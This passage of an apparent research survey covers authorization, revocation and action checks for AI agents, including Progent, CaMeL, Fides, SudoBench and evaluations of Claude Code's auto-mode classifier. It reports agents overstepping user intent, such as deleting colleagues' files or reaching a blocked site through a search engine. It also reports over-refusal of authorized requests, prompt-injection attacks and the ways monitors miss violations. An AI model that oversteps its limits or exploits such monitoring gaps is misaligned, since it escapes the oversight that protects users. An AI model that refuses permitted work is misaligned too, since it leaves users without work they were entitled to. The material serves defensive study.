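A single agent can also duplicate an order by placing it again after a timeout, when nobody knows whether the supplier received the first request. The usual protection is for the software to send the same identifier every time it repeats the request. If the supplier has already processed a request with that identifier, it ignores the repeat.

This works for a program that resends exactly the same request, but Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might split an order for 500 boxes into two orders of 250, or go to another supplier. The new requests have new identifiers, and the second supplier has no record of the first order. The company can therefore receive 1,000 boxes even if each service detects duplicates perfectly.

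Keeping the reservation in place until someone establishes the outcome helps prevent a duplicate order only if the limit is too low to cover both orders. For the single machine, the reservation leaves nothing to spend on a second one. For the boxes, the assistant's $200,000 monthly limit would easily cover both orders, so the store would allow the duplicate. To prevent this, the grant would need a limit for this task, such as 500 boxes, as well as one for the month.

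Holding reservations indefinitely would eventually stop useful work. The company's other options depend on the supplier's service. If the service reports the status of requests, the company can check whether a request succeeded. If it accepts cancellations, the company can stop an order still in progress. If it only detects duplicates, the company can safely retry an identical request but won't learn whether the first attempt succeeded.

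### What withdrawal can still stop

The same uncertainty applies to revocation, the withdrawal of authority. This table, based on Zhou and Zhang's analysis, shows how the effect of revocation depends on how far a request has gone.

| State of the work when the company withdraws the grant | What withdrawal can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read the contracts | The reading | Nothing from the contracts |
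| The agent has stored a copy | Further reading at the source | The copy, which needs its own controls |
| The agent has submitted an order | New orders | The submitted order, unless the supplier cancels it |
| The order has timed out | A retry | A purchase that may already exist |
| The agent has sent prices to an outsider | Further messages | The outsider's knowledge of the prices |

Withdrawals also take time to take effect. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for *v*(TTL + δ) actions in the meantime, where *v* is the agent's rate of actions, TTL is how long a token or cached permission remains valid, and δ is how long the withdrawal takes to spread. The purchasing assistant's 10,000 actions a month come to about 14 an hour. With one-hour tokens and a five-minute delay, it could take about 15 more actions after the company withdrew its authority. With the 24-hour lifetime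 in the OpenID Connect example, it could take more than 330. These figures assume an average rate, and an agent could take many more actions during a burst of orders.

Short token lifetimes limit this exposure even when a withdrawal notice never arrives. However, agents must then renew tokens more often, so an outage at the authorization server stops their work sooner.

### Which agents lose their authority

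The company may also want to withdraw one delegation without stopping every agent that received authority through it. For example, the purchasing assistant and a returns agent might both delegate to a shipping agent, which delegates to a carrier's booking agent. If the company withdraws only the purchasing assistant's delegation, the shipping agent still has authority from the returns agent.

VERA treats the delegations as a graph *G*, with an arrow from each agent to those it delegates to. Let reach(*G*) be the agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point. Withdrawing delegation *e* should remove authority from

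*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

meaning the agents that were reachable before and are not reachable afterwards. In the shipping example this set is empty.

Simpler methods can cancel too much or too little. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the shipping and booking agents unnecessarily. If there were no returns agent, both should lose their authority, but a cancellation limited to the company's own systems would miss the carrier's agent.

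Software can also fail to stop an agent when several delegations are withdrawn, if it calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results. Removing only the assistant's delegation or only the returns agent's stops nobody, but removing both should stop the shipping agent. This method missed at least one agent in roughly 21% of about 40,000 sampled sets of withdrawals on random graphs. The error would matter most after an incident, when a company is likely to withdraw many delegations at once.

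Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 single withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for connecting agents. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation was correct in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling only within one organization was correct in 49.0%. VERA was correct every time, but its own rule defines the correct answer, so the comparison is useful for showing how often the simpler methods differ from it. The workflows were controlled examples, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Shared agents do seem common, however, since 31 of 47 workflow graphs extracted from 28 public applications contained a component with more than one parent.

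The rule assumes that any one valid chain of delegation is enough. If the company requires both finance and legal to authorize the shipping agent, losing either authorization should stop the agent, and VERA would need a different formula. The rule is wrong for a hijacked shipping agent, which the company should cut off entirely. The method also assumes that services already have the organizations' correct signing keys, that organizations don't sign contradictory records, and that notice of the withdrawal has arrived. Delivering that notice is outside the method's scope.

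Under Schrock's specification, each token records in advance whether withdrawing it leaves in place any authority already passed to others or blocks new uses by everyone further down the delegation chain. This is less precise than VERA, but when the company delegates, it can see what a later withdrawal will do.

### Where the standards stand

In a March 2026 response to a NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, described the identity infrastructure that agents depend on as still maturing in use and deployment. *AI Identity*, published in April 2026, found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that services could verify cryptographically.

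NIST began its own project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April. In the paper, NIST lists existing standards that might apply, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and the Model Context Protocol, and asks how organizations should handle on-behalf-of delegation. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with a worked implementation built in its laboratories. The initial project covers agents inside enterprises and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover an unfamiliar supplier's agent at the end of the purchasing chain.

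NIST then published the August post on existing practices and, on 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Both are blog posts meant to inform the project, and neither sets a standard.

New protocols are appearing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardizes OAuth. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft there, and drafts expire within six months unless renewed or replaced. *AI Identity* describes one of the new protocols, AIMS, as early-stage. Two separate proposals share the name AAuth. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) proposes tokens whose permissions narrow at each delegation, that cannot outlast their parent token, and that include a fingerprint of the user's original instruction. That version of ACAP expired in September. Schrock's draft, dated 11 August, is classed as experimental.

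The drafts overlap, and even basic questions remain open. Flanagan reports that participants in a joint session at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates a helper, because the company may want to withdraw the helper's authority without disabling every other copy. There is also still no agreement on what a service needs to know about such a helper.

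Much of what a delegation chain needs has therefore been specified, and some of it works in software, but evidence from separate organizations is missing. VERA's organizations were labels on agents in the researchers' workflows, Muruaga used synthetic benchmarks with no data from deployed systems, and *Delegation Without Trust* ran its attacks in a single test environment. None of these experiments included a partner organization that keeps its own records, applies updates late, or interprets a permission differently.

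A company and a real supplier could start a test by withdrawing a grant while orders are in progress and some have timed out. They would then count the actions that take effect after the withdrawal, the amount spent beyond the shared limit, and the agents stopped by mistake. They should repeat the test with the connection between them interrupted, because withdrawal is most needed when messages are late or lost.

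## Checking each action before it takes effect

Limiting a token to packaging orders under $5,000 works only if software checks each order against that limit. A company can do this at several enforcement points after the purchasing assistant decides to order and before the order reaches the supplier's warehouse.

Suppose the assistant decides to order 500 boxes. Usually it makes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives values such as the supplier, the item and the quantity. If it fills in a form on the supplier's website instead, the browser sends the completed form to the site's server in an HTTP request. Either way, the operating system opens a network connection and the supplier's service receives the order.

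| Where the check runs | Information available there | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool, the values and the user's task | Actions that don't use a tool call, and effects inside the tool |
| Browser request | The web address and the submitted data | Local files and programs, and which text led the agent to make the request |
| Operating system | Nearly every file, program and connection the agent uses | What the data means, and often the data itself |
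| Receiving service | The account, the exact order and the service's own records | The user's task, and what the agent does elsewhere |

A check can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. *guardscope* (2026), a framework for measuring this coverage, distinguishes 15 paths that an agent's actions can take. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers nearly all of them, but its records contain no content and include activity from unrelated programs. Such a record could show that the assistant contacted the supplier, but not whether it ordered 500 boxes or 5,000.

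### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some policies cannot be enforced by checking each action, wherever the check is placed. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would violate a policy. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done with different data.

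Let σ be one run of the program and *p*(σ) the test that the monitor applies to it. Schneider showed that the monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy judges each run by itself and no later step can repair a run that has already failed. Every violation must also appear after a finite number of steps:

¬*p*(σ) ⇒ there is an *i* such that ¬*p*(σ[..*i*]),

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run. Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties, because they require that some bad thing never happens.

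A monitor that checks each action can enforce access control, because attempting a forbidden operation is itself the violation. It can also enforce the assistant's monthly limit, because a running total shows which order would first exceed it. It can't enforce a rule about information flow, because whether an email reveals one supplier's price to another depends partly on what the assistant would have written had the price been different, and the monitor can check only the run that took place.

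A company can get around this by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a monitor that forbids sending any message after the program has read a file. Muruaga's rule against reading contracts and emailing outsiders in the same session is similar. It would block the price leak, but also much of the assistant's ordinary correspondence.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies these limits to agents and concludes that a monitor that checks one run at a time cannot enforce some restrictions on the purpose for which an agent uses data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) recounts later theory showing that monitors that can suppress actions and reinsert them afterward enforce a larger class of policies than monitors that can only stop the program.

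### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call before it runs. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when the call's arguments meet stated conditions. Ordinary software applies the rules, starting with those that forbid, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message giving the reason, so it can try another approach.

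A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that it must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model proposes limiting posts to that account.

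Progent treats these two changes differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for any call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if a malicious email has influenced the model that proposes the changes.

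The proof assumes that the user's request is benign and that the agent acts only through the tool calls Progent checks. Because a model wrote the first policy, the proof doesn't establish that the policy was right. It also doesn't establish that the approver will refuse a bad expansion of it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent.

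However, these figures provide little evidence about the proof, because the main tests approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The proved property therefore restricted nothing, and the protection came from the quality of the policies that the model, GPT-4o, wrote. The first policy, without later changes, had already brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions gave better protection than accepting them, and human review brought the rate to zero. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read.

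Progent also helped models that were already hard to attack. It cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. But results on fixed attack sets can overstate protection, because real attackers can adapt to a defence they know about.

### CaMeL and Fides: tracking where data came from

A rule that checks only values may be unable to distinguish between an account number taken from the company's supplier list and one that arrived in an email. CaMeL and Fides, two systems from 2025, also check where the data came from.

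*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL separates planning from reading. One model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the system opens any email or web page. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts values such as an amount or a date from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the sources each value depends on, and checks a policy before each tool call.

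Untrusted text therefore cannot add steps to the plan or change their order, a guarantee known as control-flow integrity. It can still supply a wrong amount for a payment already in the plan, so CaMeL also needs policies about data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use a subset of Python whose features make the plans hard to analyse beforehand and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language instead.

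An agent also cannot plan everything in advance for requests such as "do what the warehouse's email asks". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed at Microsoft. Fides instead lets the agent choose one step at a time and attaches labels to the data.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the result. Suppose the company and supplier A may read A's contract, while the company and supplier B may read B's. Only the company may then read a comparison of the two. Before a tool sends information to a set of recipients *R*, Fides checks that

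*R* ⊆ *S*,

where *S* is the set of permitted readers. An email to A containing the comparison fails this check, so Fides can stop the price leak that ordinary permissions leave open. A separate rule allows consequential actions, such as payments, only when trusted data led to them.

Applied simply, that rule would leave an agent able to do very little, because once the model has read one supplier's email, every later decision is untrusted. Fides therefore puts untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If a decision depends on what the text says, the model can have a second, isolated model answer a question about it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may allow actions based on that answer because a yes or no carries so little information.

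Zhou and Zhang point out that even a one-bit answer can cause harm. If the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release, a false "yes" sends the draft out. The source must therefore have the authority to answer that question.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, secret data cannot affect what an outsider observes. The property doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the assistant emails supplier A only when supplier B is cheaper, A can infer from receiving an email that B is cheaper. Costa and colleagues judged that preventing this would be too restrictive because it would essentially prohibit public output after any secret input, much like Schneider's rule against sending after reading. The proof also treats the language model as deterministic, and the protection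 depends on correct labels.

Researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With label checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or Fides, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy allowed. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

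| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks provide the protection, and the rest of Fides lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks alone prevent. Averaged across the four types, completion fell from 84% to 42% with checks alone, and Fides raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

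A better model won't recover all the lost tasks, because many of those in banking required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The zero also depends on favourable labelling, because the researchers marked a type of field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own records would have to guess which ones an attacker could reach.

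### Actions that never reach the check

The guarantees above cover only actions that pass through the enforcement point, and the proofs by Wei and Xiong have the same limit. Developers can build Progent into an agent, or users can route an existing agent's traffic through it. Routing traffic this way needs no changes to the agent's code, but it misses any tool built into the agent.

Agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing, as a person would, are harder to check, and Progent excludes them. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain that a rule about clicking at particular coordinates is meaningless because the same spot might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Rules about navigation also fail. When they blocked an agent from going directly to a website, it found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

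ceLLMate is a browser extension that checks HTTP requests. Placing an order sends a recognizable request to the shop's server, no matter how the agent reached the checkout page. The site's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that records which requests correspond to which actions, and a policy can then allow orders only up to $50. A limit per order would still permit two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

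ceLLMate blocked the attacks in a benchmark called WASP and added 7.25–15% to response times. It depends heavily on the sitemap, though. Meng and colleagues made one by hand for 51 operations on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and where a sitemap is incomplete the agent has no more protection than before. The extension also assumes that the agent cannot open local files or change browser settings. It doesn't track whether untrusted text caused a request, so it would allow a permitted order placed for a bad reason.

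Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner has no access to the screen, so it writes a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive page cannot add a new action, but it can make the program take the wrong branch. The researchers expect any defence against this to be probabilistic.

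Moving the check into the operating system covers more paths but requires more complicated rules. *Tether* (2026) tests a policy with 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Because people make mistakes in policies of that size, Tether has a language model write a proof that the policy can never permit a stated violation, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. This catches errors in the rules but doesn't show a company which of its agent's actions are ever checked against them.

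*guardscope* analyses a control's code to predict which paths the control can check, then compares the actions the control checked with the kernel's record of what happened. The company should do the same with a few weeks of the assistant's ordinary work before relying on any figure for blocked attacks.

### What happens when the model decides

Many agents have no such check, which leaves the model to decide whether each action is allowed. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited four open-source runtimes that connect models to chat channels and tools: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do. IronClaw kept such an identifier internally but dropped it before the prompt reached the model. SecLawAI passed on a chat number and a first name, which it had not verified.

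The runtimes had some checks, such as rules about which chats can reach the agent and which tools only its owner can use. But Siu and colleagues found none that compared a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that prompted it. OpenClaw's developers deliberately left out such checks because they designed it as a personal assistant for one trusted person. This becomes a problem when an agent serves several people or reads documents from outsiders.

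The researchers tested how well models decide by writing 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, and the memo says to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The two scenarios differ only in who wrote the memo. The agent should send the list if the writer was a verified member of staff and refuse if it was an unverified outsider. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

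This example belongs to a group of 45 pairs that vary the author of a document. In another 45, the user either has or lacks permission for the action. In the last 45, a verified colleague's document contains a request that the session's permissions may or may not allow.

Siu and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in April and May 2026. They gave the models no authorization context, a label stating who wrote each document, a list of permissions, or both the label and the list. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of pairs.

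| Context given to the model | Both halves right | Acted in neither half | Acted in both halves | Acted only when unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 34.4 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
| Source label | 20.1 | 34.3 | 43.0 | 2.5 |
| Permission list | 45.9 | 37.4 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Both | 49.3 | 36.2 | 13.6 | 0.9 |

Without context, a model cannot distinguish the two halves, so the 5.8% reflects random variation and no model could reliably do better. With both kinds of context, models refused 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40%. The share of authorized requests they completed stayed between 61% and 63%.

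The researchers then calculated that a perfect check, which blocked every unauthorized call, would raise the pass rate only from 49.3% to 62.9%. Blocking would correct the 13.6% of pairs in the table in which the model acted both times. In the remaining 37.1%, the model never made the authorized call, and blocking calls can't correct that.

Schneider's limit applies here too, because "the assistant eventually places the order" is not a safety property. At any moment, the assistant could still place the order next. A more powerful monitor might insert the missing order, but it would have to determine which order the manager wanted, which is the agent's job.

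In 22% of 500 sampled failures on authorized requests, models refused because the material seemed sensitive, without mentioning anyone's authority. In another 12%, they claimed that an authorization was missing when the runtime had not reported one missing. Adding the permission list to the source label made the first error less common but the second more common.

With full context, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33–61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 64.4%. The pattern was the same in 45 similar pairs set in a hospital.

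Some of the failures may be artefacts of the test. With full context, 15% of the failures on authorized requests came from a five-turn limit, and excluding them raises completion to about 67%. A run also ended when a model replied without calling a tool, so a model that asked the user to confirm would have failed. Many companies would want an agent to ask before following a memo's instruction to email a client list. All ten models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the exact rates may not describe current models, although the arithmetic of blocking applies to any model.

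### Whether authorization is the control plane

Wei and Xiong's theory leads them to the broad conclusion that "authorization, not model alignment, is the control plane for agentic AI." Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend, and a control plane is the part of a system that determines what the other parts may do. They compare the model to a talented but corruptible employee whose proposals someone always checks.

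SudoBench supports the part of the claim about preventing unauthorized actions. Even with full context, models carried out about one in seven unauthorized requests, and the rate varied widely by model. In the 90 pairs that depend on permissions, a simple lookup would have blocked every unauthorized request. In the 45 pairs that depend on who wrote a document, the check must identify which text caused the call. Permission lists don't contain that information, so a perfect check for these pairs is an upper bound that systems such as CaMeL can only approach.

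The claim fails as an account of what makes an agent do its job properly. More than a third of authorized requests went undone, and no enforcement point could have changed that. An enforcement point also cannot ensure that the assistant chooses well among the suppliers it may use. Wei and Xiong's own theorem on untrusted text is consistent with much of this, since it limits which effects can occur but does not determine which of them do occur or whether the task gets finished.

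The control plane they describe has also been only partly built. They mapped 55 recent systems onto five functions (granting authority, planning within it, delegating it, tracking data, and recording what has been used) and found that no system covered all five. Where coverage is missing, as on a website without an agent sitemap, the company still depends on the model's judgement.

Siu and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others can run enforcement systems on the same pairs. Running Progent and CaMeL on it would replace the perfect check with real ones, which can miss unauthorized calls and block authorized ones. The 63% is therefore an upper limit for those ten models, and a company should expect a working system to fall below it.

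## Asking a person or a second model to approve actions

Progent and MiniScope both prompt a person for approval when an agent needs more than its current permissions allow. The person can consider things no written rule covers, such as whether the company would take on a new packaging supplier this month. The action also waits for an answer, so the person can still stop a mistake. This gives little protection if the person approves requests without reading them.

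If the manager had to approve all 10,000 of the purchasing assistant's consequential actions each month and spent ten seconds on each, reviewing them would take almost 28 hours. If one action in a thousand were unauthorized, the manager would be looking for ten bad requests among 9,990 good ones.

### How repetition weakens a prompt

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, used to ask before every such action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing many of them.

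The approval rate alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were bad. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its permission requests, which is stronger evidence, although people may reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.

Measuring attention directly requires planting a request that should be refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

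The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused, so combining the two checks would have blocked only those 6 more than the classifier did alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester received only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who click fastest would also reach 50 prompts soonest, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Even the early rate is worrying, because fairly fresh reviewers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

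The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. The testers also risked less than developers working on their own code. And a clearly dangerous command is easier for a classifier to catch than an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect who chose which mode and for what work.

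Many people turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Without a classifier, even an imperfect one, those sessions would have no check at all.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

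### A second model as the approver

Auto mode, which uses the classifier, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

The classifier checks only some actions. The agent can read and search immediately, and it can take any action the user's own narrow rules allow. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the creation of helper agents.

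The check has two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model receives the same material again and reasons through the decision before answering.

That material consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, since planted instructions usually arrive there. As a result, if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since added a few facts about the context, such as whether code is going to a public or a private repository.

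When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running unattended.

A separate detector scans incoming text for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, the latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts, so auto mode had few attacks left to stop.

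### How much 52 cases can tell

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of those cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage therefore greatly reduces interruptions but increases misses.

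Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine cases. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, 9/52, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result runs from about 9% to 30%. The data are therefore compatible with a classifier that misses one overstep in eleven and with one that misses almost one in three.

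This interval accounts only for random sampling error. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude oversteps that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the quick filter and compare designs, which tends to make the measured rate better than it would be on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mistook something that resembled consent for approval of the action, without checking what the consent covered. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked it to overwrite the project's shared history.

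### An independent test with vague instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode for this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Some requests name a single target, while others refer to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets. Jobs the user may cancel appear alongside similar ones that belong to other people or other parts of the system.

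The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each action with an answer key, and a human reviewer agreed with the model on 44 of 50 sampled actions. By the model's labels, 142 actions affected at least one forbidden target. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a false negative rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions.

This figure and Anthropic's 17% can both be right, because they measure different things. One difference is that the classifier in the test never received edits to files in the project folder. Those files held the live lists of jobs and stored data, so an agent that couldn't find the usual command could delete something by editing a file. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 142 violations. Among the actions it did receive, the classifier missed 64 of 91 violations (70.3%), so the unchecked edits explain only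 about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results.

The rest of the difference comes from which cases were tested and what counted as a violation. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote AmPermBench's requests to leave the limits unclear, whereas Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. Someone had considered each of Anthropic's cases a problem, but AmPermBench counts any target outside the answer key as a violation, however small the consequence.

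Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the benchmark in November on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 violations, the checker in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. These counts can't be used to rank the products because each checker judged a different agent's actions. The counts also vary between runs. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 Claude Code actions in two further comparisons, the classifier missed 10 in one and 16 in the other.

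| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Violations missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real oversteps and ordinary calls | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, actions sent to the classifier | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
| Yang and colleagues, newer version | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

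### When the limit is missing from the request

Of the 143 violations Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose, and the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. Much of the 81% therefore probably reflects how badly a checker guesses unstated limits.

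The missing rule doesn't fully explain the classifier's failures. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic's examples of what to block include an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name. By that standard, the classifier should have stopped many of these actions even without the missing rule.

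Yang and colleagues next added a statement of the permitted environment, owner and part of the system to each request, and had each product's checker judge the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Violations missed, original request | Violations missed, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
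| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model didn't have this effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more violations with one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block. Extra information about the targets didn't reduce misses overall until the checker was also told the limits. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker that hasn't been told whether colleagues' files are off limits.

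Stating the limits helped the agents themselves even more. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no violations in 384 runs. But the stated limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a manager's instructions often are not. Even with the limits stated, Codex approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, nearly always noting that the damage would be small or reversible. A low risk of damage doesn't make an action authorized, and an approval system needs a rule for what happens when its judgements of risk and authorization disagree.

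Writing "only listed packaging suppliers, and no prepayment" into the purchasing assistant's grant would be better than buying a more capable model to judge whether an order seems acceptable. Ordinary software could then enforce much of these limits, and the classifier would handle the cases that need interpretation.

### Making requests easier to judge

Researchers have proposed many ways for agents to ask users fewer or better questions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 such systems and tried five commercial agents. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None of the 21 systems fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

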